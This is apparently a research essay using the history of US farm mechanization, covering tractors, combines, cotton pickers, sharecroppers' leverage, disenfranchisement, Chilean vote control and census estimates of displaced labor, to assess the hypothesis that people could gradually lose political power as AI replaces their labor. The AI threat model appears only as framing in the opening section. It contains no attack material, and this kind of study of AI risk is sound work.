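# How farm mechanization shifted political power, and what it implies for gradual disempowerment by AI

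## Farm work before the tractor, and what is meant by leverage

Farm mechanization is the replacement of human and animal work by engine-driven machines. In the United States most of it happened between about 1915 and 1970, when tractors and harvesting machines took over the work of nearly all the horses and mules and of millions of people. Economists and historians know a good deal about how this affected farm size, food costs and migration. It is less settled whether a group loses its political voice when machines make its work unnecessary.

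Comparisons between farm machines and artificial intelligence (AI) are usually about jobs. In *The roots of the crises facing American agriculture*, Sen (2025) suggested that workers whose jobs AI now threatens have something in common with the redundant farmworkers of the last century, and asked which tasks people can still do better than machines.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence gradually, with no sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without them. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and that need pushed governments toward public schooling and wider voting rights. A state funded by taxes on AI profits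 would have little reason to keep its citizens represented. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of being needed is hard to observe, because no society has ever done without human labor. Farming offers a partial view of it because particular groups of farm people stopped being needed where they lived, even though the country as a whole still needed workers.

### American farming around 1910

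About 32 million Americans, or 35 percent of the population, lived on farms in 1910, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Farms and Farm Structure*. Their number had grown by ten million since 1880, though their share of the population had shrunk. Three quarters of the people who worked on farms were family members. Most farms produced a mix of goods. Almost 90 percent raised chickens, and more than 80 percent kept dairy cows.

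Horses and mules did nearly all the pulling. White, in an economic history of the tractor, puts their number at more than 24 million, or three to four for the average farm. They pulled plows, planters, cultivators, mowers and reapers, and hauled people and crops to town. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that a grown farm horse needed the crop from about three acres a year, and that farm draft animals together consumed the output of roughly 22 percent of all harvested cropland.

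The work came in bursts, and a farm had to keep enough animals and find enough people for the busiest weeks of the year. Plowing took about 60 percent of the power that a wheat crop needed, so many farmers fed one or two extra horses all year to get through it. The need for workers usually peaked at harvest. The central wheat belt needed more than 100,000 hands from other states every summer, according to *Sources of Supply and Conditions of Employment of Harvest Labor* (Lescohier 1924), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Nearly half of the hands the department's agents asked about their upbringing had grown up in cities.

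Cotton was a harder problem because the bolls ripen over two or three months. Pickers had to go through each field two or three times, and cotton left standing in the rain could stain or fall. A grower could not predict when picking would start or how many dry hours there would be. Heinicke and Grove (2005), in *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*, argue that this uncertainty explains a lot about the southern plantation. By keeping families on the land all year, a planter protected himself against a shortage of pickers in the fall, and the families got some protection against unemployment. Growers in the dry West, who had three to five times as many hours to bring the crop in, relied on local day labor and traveling crews instead.

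### Who worked the land, and who could vote

Hired hands had the weakest tie to any one place. They worked for wages by the day, the month or the season and had no claim on land or crop. Of the wheat hands who told Lescohier's interviewers where they lived, only 15 percent were residents of the state they were working in, 70 percent had homes in other states, and 15 percent had no permanent home.

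Tenants and sharecroppers are easy to confuse, partly because both might hand over half a crop. A tenant rented land, controlled it for the term of the lease and paid the landlord in cash or in kind. A sharecropper worked a landlord's plot in return for part of the crop. *Post-Civil War Southern Agriculture and the Law* (Woodman, 1979) showed that lawmakers and judges in the southern states distinguished sharply between the two, usually as early as the 1870s. They treated the cropper as a wage laborer paid in cotton, who had, in the words of a 1923 ruling, no "dominion or control over the premises". There were exceptions in both directions. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that a cropper's share was his own property, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia, while North Carolina's legislature put even a tenant's crop in the landlord's possession until the landlord had divided it.

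This legal point complicates the statistics. Census takers did not list croppers separately until 1920, and then they counted them as a kind of tenant, each with his own "farm", even though the landowner made many of the decisions. So many of the Southern farms that disappeared in later censuses were plots on somebody else's plantation.

Owners of family farms worked their own land, mostly with relatives, and hired help at the busiest times. The census table *Farm operators in the U.S. by race, 1900 to 1997* gives 6.37 million farm operators of all kinds in 1910, of whom 893,000 were Black. Only about a quarter of those Black farmers owned land. Large landowners, the cotton planters of the South and the big growers of the West, depended on other people's labor more than a Kansas wheat farmer did. Market towns had merchants, banks and cotton gins that served the farms. A storekeeper there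 cared much more about how many families lived on the land than about who owned it.

Each of these groups included people who could vote and people who could not. Outside the South, a male citizen could generally vote whether he owned a farm, rented one, or kept a store in town. Women had full voting rights in only a handful of western states. Most harvest hands could vote at home if they got back in time, but states required a period of residence, which shut out men who had no fixed home. Most immigrants who had not become citizens could not vote anywhere.

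In the South, farm employers kept the vote and many of their workers lost it. By 1908, all eleven states of the former Confederacy had passed laws that pushed Black voting close to zero (Gray and Jenkins 2024, *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970*). The main tool was the poll tax, a fee of one or two dollars a year (about $30 to $60 in 2022 money). A voter had to pay it months ahead and show the receipt at the polls, and some states made him pay for missed years too. This was a lot of money for a sharecropper who saw cash once a year. Seven of the eleven states added literacy tests, which local registrars graded as they pleased. Many poor whites lost the vote along with Black citizens. From 1904 to 1948, turnout in presidential elections averaged under 26 percent in the South and 67 percent elsewhere.

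### Leverage, bargaining power and influence

All of this makes "power" too blunt a word. It helps to separate three things that a group might have.

*Economic leverage* is the ability to win concessions by withholding something others need, such as labor, taxes or purchases. *Bargaining power* is what a worker or group can win from an employer in wages, conditions or security. It depends on leverage and on each side's *outside option*, its best alternative if they don't reach a deal. A picker with a factory job waiting in Chicago has a better outside option than one with no savings and a debt at the plantation store. *Political influence* is how far a group's wishes affect laws, public spending and who holds office.

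After the Civil War, planters in the cotton South still had land but could no longer compel anyone to work it, which gave freed people leverage. They refused contracts that looked too much like slavery and pressed to work separate plots instead of in gangs. Sharecropping grew partly out of that pressure. But poverty and the withdrawal of federal aid, Woodman notes, limited what freed people could win with their leverage.

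Black farm workers in the South lost the vote between 1890 and 1908, though no machine had replaced them. Planters still needed pickers every fall, and a family that disliked its landlord could look for another at the end of the year. Southern states passed laws against luring away another man's workers, but historians still disagree about how firmly those laws held people in place. The workers therefore kept their leverage and some modest bargaining power but lost their political influence, and the loss showed in public spending. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, found that disenfranchisement cut the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 percent and had no significant effect in white schools.

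White Democrats took the vote from Black sharecroppers in Mississippi a generation before the tractor arrived, while planters still needed their labor. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that being needed protects a group's political rights. It also limits what we can learn about machines from the cotton South, because these sharecroppers had already lost the vote. They could still lose their leverage over the planters and whatever security came with it.

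### What the machines did, and what they left for people

The tractor replaced draft animals and the people who drove and fed them. The first gasoline models were huge. They could plow and run other equipment by a belt, but they could not pass between rows of growing corn or cotton to clear the weeds. General-purpose tractors, which arrived in the mid-1920s, could also weed between rows because they had high clearance and narrow front wheels. A shaft called the power take-off let the engine drive whatever implement the tractor was towing.

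Picking cotton and much of the hoeing remained hand work, which left southern landlords needing far fewer people in spring but as many as ever in the fall. *Labor for the Picking* (Whatley, 1983) describes how many of them replaced share tenants and mules with tractors and wage laborers during the 1930s, well before a workable cotton picker was on sale.

A tractor could also shift bargaining power to the farmer without putting anyone out of work. Olmstead and Rhode report that, in numerous government studies, one of its main attractions was that farmers could finish the work on time without relying on hired help. A hired man who asked for more money in plowing season then had less leverage, because the farmer could more easily manage without him.

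The **combine** joined two older machines, the reaper that cut the grain and the thresher that beat it loose from the chaff. Ranchers in the arid West had used combines since the 1880s, some pulled by teams of forty or more animals. Ordinary wheat farmers bought combines once tractors could pull smaller ones. Before the combine, one crew cut and stacked the wheat and another threshed it. With a combine, the job needed a driver and someone to haul the grain away. It mainly displaced traveling harvest hands, who had the least standing in the places where they worked.

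The mechanical cotton picker came later, with International Harvester beginning production in 1948. The machine pushes rows of moistened, spinning spindles through the plant, and the fiber winds onto them and pulls free of the boll. It left more cotton behind than human pickers did, particularly in the humid states. It also didn't remove weeds, so planters still hired people to hoe until chemical weedkillers replaced them. But the picker eliminated the fall peak in demand for labor, which had been the main reason to keep families on the plantation.

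The **tomato harvester** spread through California in the 1960s. It cuts the whole plant at ground level, shakes off the fruit and carries it along a belt. It could not have worked without plant breeders, who developed a tomato that ripened all at once and was tough enough to survive the shaking. For some years people still did one large task, riding beside the belt and throwing out green and rotten fruit. Electronic sorters later took over most of that work.

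### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Being needed may give workers power, or it may mainly give employers a reason to coerce them. We can use theory to work out what to expect in each case, but not to determine which one happened in Arkansas.

Censuses count people, farms and machines, so they are better evidence of when changes happened than of why. Farmworkers may leave because a machine has replaced them, or growers may buy machines because their workers have already left for better pay. Real pay for cotton picking more than doubled during World War II, according to Heinicke and Grove, and growers started buying mechanical pickers soon after. Counts of workers and machines alone would fit either explanation.

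Researchers usually address this problem with natural experiments, which use an accident of nature or policy to compare places that were alike except for their exposure to some change. Naidu compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state line, which tend to share soil and crops but had different voting laws. A related method, difference-in-differences, compares how outcomes changed over time in exposed and unexposed places. Such studies can isolate a cause fairly convincingly, but only for the places and years studied and only for outcomes that somebody recorded, and there are far more records of wages and turnout than of whether a county sheriff listened to farmworkers.

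Comparisons between countries cover many more cases, but countries differ in many ways besides how mechanized their farms are. Case histories can trace the order of events and sometimes the motives, such as when a planter wrote to a senator about his labor supply. But historians tend to write about places where something dramatic happened, so their cases may not be typical. Legislative records show who got what from Congress, which makes them useful for studying farm owners, who had votes and well-organized lobbies. They are much less useful for studying sharecroppers and harvest hands, few of whom had a representative with any reason to speak for them.

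## Theory: does being needed bring power or coercion?

A planter who needs forty pickers every fall has a reason to pay them enough to stay, but also a reason to make it hard for them to leave. Social scientists have built theories on both. Once a machine can do the picking, workers lose leverage under the first kind of theory, while under the second, landowners lose a motive for coercion. According to a theory of how groups organize, landowners may also gain influence as they become fewer.

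### Concessions under threat

Workers can strike, leave or revolt, and the best-known formal model deals with revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them. In their model, a rich minority governs, and the poor majority occasionally gets a real chance to overthrow it. The rich can respond by handing over money or by extending the vote. Handing over money costs them less, but the poor know the payments will stop when the danger passes. Extending the vote lets the majority set taxes even when there is no threat of revolt.

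Suppose, using invented numbers, that taxing the rich as heavily as possible would give each poor household $10 a year, and that a revolution would be worth only $4 a year to each because the fighting destroys so much. If a revolt is possible every other year, the rich pay about half the time. The payments then average $5 a year, so the poor do better by accepting them than by revolting. If a revolt is possible only one year in twenty, the payments average 50 cents a year, and the rich can prevent a revolution only by extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson call the chance of a feasible revolt *q* and derive the threshold above which temporary payments are enough and the rich don't have to extend the vote.

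Oddly, this implies that a better-organized poor majority is less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the franchise.

Acemoglu and Robinson's British evidence is fairly direct. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, told Parliament that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A year earlier, in the Swing Riots, farm laborers had smashed threshing machines across southern England. But the reform, which passed in 1832, did not give those laborers the vote. It mainly helped the middle classes and left 23 million people without a vote, and most farm laborers had to wait until 1884. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that reform also came about partly because elites came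 to believe in democracy, rival factions wanted new supporters, and the middle class pushed for it. But they argue that fear of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to poorer people.

This model applies to tractors only indirectly. Nobody in it goes on strike, and the poor have power because they can overthrow the government, whether or not anyone needs their work. Machines would weaken the poor only by making revolt harder, for example by scattering people who used to live on the same plantation. Machines could also strengthen them, because many displaced farmworkers moved to cities, and Acemoglu and Robinson note that crowding into cities may make revolt easier.

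The model also assumes that the vote is permanent once the rich grant it. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999), Acemoglu and Robinson dropped that assumption and let the rich end democracy by a coup. The rich are more tempted to do this in very unequal societies. Black southerners had the vote and lost it without a national coup. So a group that wins rights while it is dangerous may not keep them afterward.

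### A ceiling on the wage

Strikes and quitting are more ordinary kinds of pressure, but a machine limits the wage they can win. Suppose, using invented figures, that picking a bale of cotton takes 100 hours by hand, and that a machine can do it for $30, including fuel, the driver and the cost of the machine itself. Hand picking also costs $30 when the wage is 30 cents an hour. No higher wage can last, even if every picker joins a union, because growers would save money by switching to the machine.

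In practice the ceiling is less exact, because machines don't suit every field and some growers can't raise the money for one. It also isn't a floor, because many pickers will leave if they can earn 50 cents in a factory, regardless of what the machine costs.

### Landowners who need cheap labor

Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) compared how several large countries became modern, some as democracies and others through fascism or communism. Moore used the term *labor-repressive agriculture* for farming in which landowners depend on political means, such as law, force or traditional obligation, to keep enough people at work, with slavery as the extreme case. He excluded the American family farm of the mid-nineteenth century and hired labor where workers were really free to refuse a job and move on, which he thought was rare. The definition would cover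 a southern plantation that relied on vagrancy laws and a cooperative sheriff but not a Kansas wheat farm, so the theory explains little about how tractors affected politics in Kansas.

Prussia is the example that fits worst with the idea that being needed brings power. Peasants in northeastern Germany had been close to free. Then exports increased demand for the grain they grew, and from the fifteenth century the nobles expanded their estates and forced the peasants into serfdom.

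Moore wrote that English history "tempts one to say" that a country has to get rid of agriculture as a major activity before democracy can succeed. But labor was only part of his explanation, since his five conditions for democracy also include a balance between crown and nobility and a revolutionary break with the past. He also thought the poor suffered severely under both systems, free labor markets included.

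Samuels and Thomson extended the argument in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020). If landowners oppose democracy because they need cheap labor, then a tractor removes their reason, even if they own as much land as before and think no better of their workers. Samuels and Thomson expect such landowners to stop fighting voting rights, not to campaign for them, but that is enough because the coalition against democracy loses an important member. Landowners with machines may even come to want better schools, since they need mechanics and skilled drivers. Samuels and Thomson found that countries with more tractors tended to be more democratic, though they describe this as a test of plausibility and not of the mechanism.

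Samuels and Thomson agree that machines leave rural labor much weaker politically, and they give this as one reason landowners can relax. They cite Malaysia, where owners who had mechanized the rice harvest reduced advance pay, stopped providing a midday meal and stopped holding the end-of-season feast. These had been part of *paternalism*, in which a landlord provides credit, housing and protection in return for loyal, cheap labor. Landlords may lose interest in their workers' welfare once they no longer care how those workers vote.

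The argument is weakest on what landowners fear. Machines solve their problem if they fear higher wages, but not if they fear that a poor majority will tax them or divide up their land, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Machines might even make that second fear worse by leaving the countryside full of unemployed people. Samuels and Thomson reply that landowners can often protect their property and influence policy better in a democracy than under a dictator. That seems right for some countries, but it depends on the electoral rules landowners can get.

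Landowners may also give up coercion without mechanization. The political scientist Isabela Mares, whose work Samuels and Thomson discuss, studied Germany before the First World War, when industry was drawing workers off the land. Landowners supported electoral reform where labor became scarce, because keeping people in place had become too expensive, but they continued to back autocracy where labor was plentiful. The German workers benefited from having other employers who wanted to hire them.

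### Why the two effects pull against each other

The cotton example can show both power and coercion. Suppose a bale leaves the planter $60 after every cost except picking, and he pays pickers 20 cents an hour. He can pay so little because the law and the sheriff make it hard for pickers to leave. If they could leave freely, competition from other employers would push the wage up to 45 cents.

| Cost of picking a bale by machine | Highest wage the planter would pay | Loss per bale if pickers strike | Saving per bale from coercion |
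|---|---|---|---|
| No machine available | 60 cents | $40 | $25 |
| $30 | 30 cents | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | 20 cents | $0 | $0 |

Without a machine, a strike leaves the cotton in the field and the planter loses his whole $40 profit. With a $30 machine, he loses only the extra $10 that switching costs him. The machine makes coercion less valuable for the same reason. Coercion used to save him the difference between the free wage of 45 cents an hour and the coerced wage of 20 cents, but now he would use the machine rather than pay 45. If a bale takes *h* hours to pick, the coerced wage is *w* and the machine costs *c*, then the damage from a strike and the saving from coercion both equal *c* − *wh*, as long as the machine costs more than coerced labor and less than free labor.

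The number of workers also affects how much a strike could cost the planter and how much coercion saves him. Say he grows 200 bales and hires 40 pickers for 500 hours each. Without machines, a strike could cost him $8,000 and coercion saves him $5,000. If machines take over 150 bales and ten pickers do the other 50 in fields where the machine can't go, a strike could cost him $2,000 and coercion saves him $1,250.

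Whether those ten people end up with more rights depends on what coercion costs the planter. If it costs him $2,000 a year, in taxes for deputies and the loss of skilled workers who won't move to such a county, he will now give it up. If it costs him $1,000, he will keep coercing his workers, even though they can do him only a quarter of the harm they used to. So we can't tell from theory alone which way the political effect goes. Theory does suggest that workers may gain the freedom to strike at the same time as strikes lose much of their value to them.

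### How landlords used jobs to control votes in Chile

All of this assumes that landlords could use their position as employers to gain political control. There is good evidence that they did so in Chile. Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, studied the *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on large estates. Chile held regular elections, but until 1958 each party printed its own ballots and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted. Only literate people could register, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names and then went with them to the polls.

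Baland and Robinson use a model of employment to explain how landlords control their workers' votes. A landlord can't watch how hard everyone works, so he pays somewhat more than people could earn elsewhere and fires those whose plots do badly. This extra pay, which economists call a rent, gives workers something to lose, so the landlord can also threaten to fire them for voting the wrong way. Adding that condition costs him little. In the model, the threat works when the rent is worth more to the worker than voting for the party he prefers. Buying votes in bulk from a landlord is then cheaper for a party than buying them one at a time.

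In May 1958, a law replaced the party ballots with a single official one. If landlords had been controlling votes, support for the right-wing parties they favored should have dropped most where inquilinos were common. Baland and Robinson compared the elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right's share of the vote fell by 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median, and by 16.2 points in the others. In Colchagua, a province of big estates, the right's share fell from 70.2 percent to 22.5 percent. By 1965, a large number of inquilinos no longer predicted a larger right-wing vote.

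The Christian Democrats were gaining rural support in the 1960s, so the right would probably have lost ground anyway. But the link between inquilinos and right-wing votes was steady in 1949, 1953 and 1957 and had weakened by 1961, which makes it unlikely that it was already fading before 1958. Nobody recorded how many inquilinos voted, so Baland and Robinson had to assume how registration grew among different kinds of workers. Their results held up under most of the assumptions they tried, though some estimates became less precise when they allowed each province its own trend. In a separate study of land prices, they estimated that political control over workers had accounted for 25 percent of the value of Chilean land before 1958, which suggests that landlords did control their workers' votes.

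Chilean landlords needed the inquilinos and controlled them through the steady work they gave them. The inquilinos were vulnerable because life outside the estate was worse. Baland and Robinson expect this kind of control to be weaker in cities, where workers have better alternatives and employers find it harder to watch them. Having several employers compete for your labor is very different from depending on one. A machine that replaced an inquilino would presumably have freed him to vote as he chose, but he would have lost his house and income. Chile doesn't test this because the change there was to the ballot.

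### Fewer owners with more at stake

Landowners also lobby, and being few may help them do it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued, against common belief, that people with a shared interest will not necessarily organize to pursue it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government price support is worth $1 million to cotton growers and that a campaign to win it costs $50,000. If there are ten equal growers, each gains $100,000, so any one of them would come out ahead even after paying for the whole campaign. If there are 10,000, each gains $100 whether or not he contributes, so he has little reason to contribute. Once there are more than twenty growers, none would gain enough to fund the campaign alone.

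Olson concluded that large groups act only if something compels their members to contribute, as compulsory membership does in many unions, or if members get a separate benefit that outsiders can't have. Small groups can act without either, although they usually do less than would be best for them.

By this logic, farm owners should become better organized as machines let each of them work more land and their number falls. I would not rely heavily on that decline, because the United States still had more than two million farms in 1970, far too many to count as a small group. The argument works better for a single crop with a few big growers. For large lobbies, Olson argued instead that people join for other services and that the lobby's political power is a by-product. A farm cooperative can keep its members this way even if none of them would donate to a political campaign.

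The theory is bleak for displaced workers, since it gives no reason to assume that sharecroppers would organize just because they had been hurt. The political scientist David Truman had argued that hardship and dislocation lead people to form associations, which then put pressure on the government. Olson answered that, if so, British unions should have taken off during the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly grew in the calmer years after 1850. He admitted that legal bans may have held them back earlier.

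Farm policy around the world roughly fits Olson's theory. Krueger (1996) described the puzzle that rich countries, where farmers are a small minority, usually subsidize them, while poor countries, where farmers are the majority, usually tax them heavily. Olson, in *Agricultural Exploitation and Subsidization*, argued that this is because farmers in rich countries can act together more easily. But rich countries differ in other ways too. For example, their citizens spend a smaller share of their income on food, so they may not notice or mind higher prices. Some scholars also doubt that large, scattered groups are as weak as Olson believed. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) discusses one such challenge, Gunnar Trumbull's book *Strength in Numbers*.

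### What would tell the theories apart

Landowners' behavior is probably the best test. If they opposed workers' rights because they needed cheap labor, then planters who bought machines should have softened their opposition sooner than planters who still relied on hand picking. Their representatives should have become less hostile to voting rights, welfare and rural schools, and this should show up in letters, lobbying and roll-call votes. If machines mainly destroyed workers' leverage, the hostility should have continued, and workers' existing rights should have become less secure.

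The order of events also helps decide between the theories. Concessions would favor the leverage theory if they followed strikes or riots by people whom growers still needed, and Moore's account if they came after the machines in places where farmworkers had hardly protested. The evidence would be harder to interpret if the pressure came from people who had already moved to a city, because their power would have come from work and votes there.

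Wages are useful evidence only if we know why workers left. If machines pushed them out, the pay of those who stayed should have fallen behind pay in similar places without machines, but if better jobs drew them away, it should have risen. It also makes sense to track votes and security separately, because the same family could become free to vote as it chose and also lose its house.

If Olson's theory explains farm owners' power, government support per farm should have grown as farms became fewer, especially in crops dominated by a few large growers. But farm owners may also have kept their influence through malapportionment, in which legislative districts of unequal population give some voters more weight than others. In that case, support per farm should have dropped once courts made the districts equal, however few and well organized the owners had become.

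## Census evidence: how fast machines replaced animals and farm labor

Most of these tests depend on whether landowners and workers changed their behavior before or after the machines came. The date of the machines' arrival varies a good deal with what one counts. In 1950 fewer than half of American farms had a tractor, yet tractors supplied 88 percent of the pulling power on farms. Both figures come from census and other government records that Olmstead and Rhode assembled.

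| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | about 93% | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 79.9% | 40.0% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 71.5% | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 54.0% | 87.7% |
| 1959–60 | 72.3% | 30.6% | 96.6% |
| 1969 | 80.8% | 20.0% | no estimate |

The share of farms with a tractor rose slowly because it counts a 20-acre farm and a 600-acre farm equally, and big farms bought tractors first. It also leaves out farmers who paid a neighbor to plow for them. In studies from 1915 to 1922, 40 percent or more of tractors did some work for hire. By 1940, nearly a quarter of farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal. The census also counted sharecroppers' plots as farms, so a plantation plowed entirely with the planter's own tractor could appear as one farm with a tractor and dozens without.

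Tractors' share of horsepower, by contrast, overstates how far they had replaced animals, because tractors gained share partly by adding power that farms had never had. Total pulling power on farms more than quadrupled between 1910 and 1960, while harvested cropland hardly changed. In 1940 tractors supplied 65 percent of the total, but the horses and mules still on farms could pull about 70 percent as much as in 1910. The number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to about 3 million by 1960, with most of the drop after 1930.

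A third measure is Olmstead and Rhode's estimate of how much of each year's new farm power came from young animals and how much from new tractors. By the mid-1920s animals made up only 15 to 30 percent of it, except at the bottom of the Depression. Tractors therefore provided more than half of new power by the mid-1920s and more than half of total horsepower during the 1930s, but more than half of farms had them only after 1950. New power is probably the best guide to what farmers expected, while the number of animals is a better guide to how many people still had work driving and feeding them.

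The gap between the measures comes from the fact that horses last a long time. Breeders reacted quickly. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio they were tempted to call "Dobbin's q" after a similar measure in finance. When the ratio fell by 10 percent and stayed down, the number of colts relative to the number of horses fell by about 7 to 9 percent. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) typically fell by more than two thirds between about 1915 and the mid-1920s. By 1931 breeders were producing only half the colts needed to keep up the herd, and the average horse or mule aged from 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Farmers went on working the animals they had, which hid how few they meant to replace. (Whether people are like horses in this respect is another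 matter.)

### Why the tractor took forty years

A corn farmer who bought a tractor in 1920 could plow with it but still needed horses to weed between the rows. Gross (2016), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, tested how much this limit mattered. According to serial numbers from the four leading manufacturers, 96 percent of the tractors they built from 1917 to 1928 were the older kind, unsuited to row crops. International Harvester built about 200 prototypes of its general-purpose tractor, the Farmall, in 1924 and began selling it in 1925. Its executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, and only the company's president kept it going. Ford, which then dominated the market, seems to have had no such project.

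Gross then compared about 1,000 Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership rose about 4 percentage points more in counties with 10 percentage points more of their farmland in wheat, while the amount of land in corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. The result held after adjusting for farm size, mortgage debt, interest rates, climate and government relief. The 1940 census also recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor, and wheat counties had far more of the old models.

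I find this persuasive because it is hard to see why easier credit or better information would have favored wheat farmers in one decade and corn farmers in the next. Gross estimates that if corn counties had kept pace with wheat counties, tractors would have saved the Midwest another 111 million hours of work in 1930, about 10 percent of the region's hired farm labor. One company's research budget therefore partly determined when hired men in Iowa had to compete with machines.

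The historian Sally Clarke puts more weight on credit. She calculates that only about half of the Corn Belt farms large enough to profit from a tractor had one in 1929, and she argues that New Deal loans and price supports let the rest catch up. Gross objects that farmers in the Dakotas led in adopting tractors in the 1920s, even though lenders there were foreclosing on farms at very high rates. In addition, about 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930, while only 25 percent had a tractor. Credit surely mattered to some buyers, particularly on small farms, but it doesn't explain why some regions bought tractors before others.

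The Depression slowed mechanization everywhere. The number of tractors reached about a million in 1929 and did not grow quickly again until the late 1930s. Manufacturers barely cut tractor prices while other prices collapsed, so tractors became relatively more expensive. The Depression also delayed machines that were not yet on sale. International Harvester was about to build 20 experimental cotton pickers when the stock market crashed, and the company shut the project down, according to Invention & Technology's *Cotton Picker*.

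In 1940, four fifths of farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. Tractors did some jobs badly, such as hauling, until rubber tires spread in the 1930s. Some farmers were also fond of their horses. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 percent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

But the tractor also made horses cheaper. As northern farmers stopped buying them, the price of a grown horse fell by more than half in real terms between 1915 and 1925. Land that had grown feed for horses began producing for the market, and feed got cheaper too. This helps explain why so many studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors, since they used horse prices that had already fallen because of the tractor.

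Cheap animals delayed the adoption of tractors most in the South. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925, although only 1.3 percent of farms there had a tractor in 1925. Olmstead and Rhode found company records showing that Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part payment for tractors and shipped them south to get them off the local market. Other historians had already given other reasons for the South's lag, such as small farms and planters' need to keep enough workers for picking. The share of farms with a tractor in those four states was still only 3.6 percent in 1940, but it rose to 47 percent in 1959 and 71 percent in 1969.

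### How much of the fall in farm work the tractor explains

Olmstead and Rhode also estimated how many workers the tractor replaced. For the years up to 1944, they used figures from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which had compared the hours farmers needed in 1944 with the hours they needed around 1920. For later years they made their own assumptions, because by then tractors were pulling or powering most of the other new machines. At 1944 rates of work, farmers would have needed 3.67 billion more hours than they used to grow and harvest the main field crops of 1959. Of the hours saved, 1.55 billion came before the harvest and 2.12 billion during it. Olmstead and Rhode credited the tractor with three quarters of the preharvest savings and none of the harvest savings.

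| Source of the saving | Hours saved per year |
|---|---|
| Fieldwork, from about 1920 to 1944 | 0.94 billion |
| Care of animals, from about 1920 to 1944 | 0.76 billion |
| Three quarters of the saving before harvest, 1944 to 1959 | 1.16 billion |
| Care of animals after 1944, minus extra time repairing tractors | 0.58 billion |
| Total | 3.44 billion |

At 2,000 hours per worker per year, 3.44 billion hours is the work of 1.72 million people. That equals 24.3 percent of the number working on farms in 1960 and 27.3 percent of the fall in farm employment between 1910 and 1960.

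The estimate is a lower bound for several reasons. It assumes that each farmworker put in 2,000 hours a year, but few did. The usual average was between 1,640 and 1,790, and at 1,700 hours the same saving equals about 2 million workers. The calculation also leaves out labor saved by running larger, more specialized farms and by using harvesting machines, many of which ran off the tractor's engine. Olmstead and Rhode also tried a more generous assumption, attributing to the tractor all of the labor saved before harvest and a quarter of the labor saved during it. That would raise the total to about 2.2 million workers, or roughly 35 percent of the decline.

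Other machines account for much of the rest. The 2.12 billion hours saved in harvesting between 1944 and 1959 equal the work of about a million people. Cars and trucks had already saved 1.5 billion hours a year in hauling and travel by 1944, and farmers saved another 1.1 billion by growing less feed for horses. Together with the 1.72 million workers' worth of labor saved by tractors, these savings equal about 4 million of the 6.3 million workers who disappeared from farms, though saved hours didn't always push a worker out. Higher yields and further savings from trucks after 1944 probably explain part of the remainder.

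Steckel and White's *Engines of Growth* (2012) gives a much larger estimate. Steckel and White estimated what it would have taken to grow the 1954 crop with horses and mules instead of engine-driven machines. Feeding the animals would have required so much extra land that the country would have had to stop exporting grain and plow up pasture. Using the number of workers per acre in 1909, they calculated that farms would have needed 14.4 million workers, compared with the equivalent of 5.98 million full-time workers that farms actually used. They put the total gain from mechanization at $29.2 billion, or 8.0 percent of the country's output in 1954. A well-known earlier estimate put the gain from railroads in 1890 at about 1 percent.

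The estimates of 1.7 million and 8.4 million workers differ mostly because they include different things. Steckel and White count combines and mechanical pickers as well as tractors, along with the work of growing feed. They also hold labor per acre at its 1909 level, and so attribute to engines savings that may have had other causes. Their dollar figure assumes that everyone who left farming could earn the average wage in industries such as manufacturing. It measures the gain to the whole country, little of which would have reached a displaced farmhand who could not find such a job.

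The effect on bargaining power depends on whose work disappeared. Between 1910 and 1954, the number of farmers fell from about 6.0 million to 4.8 million, and the number of relatives working with them fell from 3.3 million to 1.8 million, but the number of hired hands went from 2.8 million to 3.0 million. The hired hands had much less work, though. In 1954, about 1.1 million of them worked 25 days or fewer, and the others averaged 142 days, mostly around harvest. The comparison is rough because the 1910 census recorded people's occupations and probably missed many who picked for only a week or two.

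Much of the saving was therefore in family labor. A son who no longer had to plow lost no leverage over an employer, because he had been working for his family. Hired hands did lose some leverage, because tractors took away the steady work between harvests. Men hired only for the harvest could still refuse to bring it in, but they had no work to withhold during the rest of the year.

### Lost farms and extra land

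Counting family members, farms had about two workers each throughout the period, and 1.8 in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode divided their 1.72 million workers by 1.8 and concluded that the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960 without the tractor. The average farm would have covered 239 acres instead of 297. They call this calculation crude, and it assumes that farms without tractors would have had the same number of workers each.

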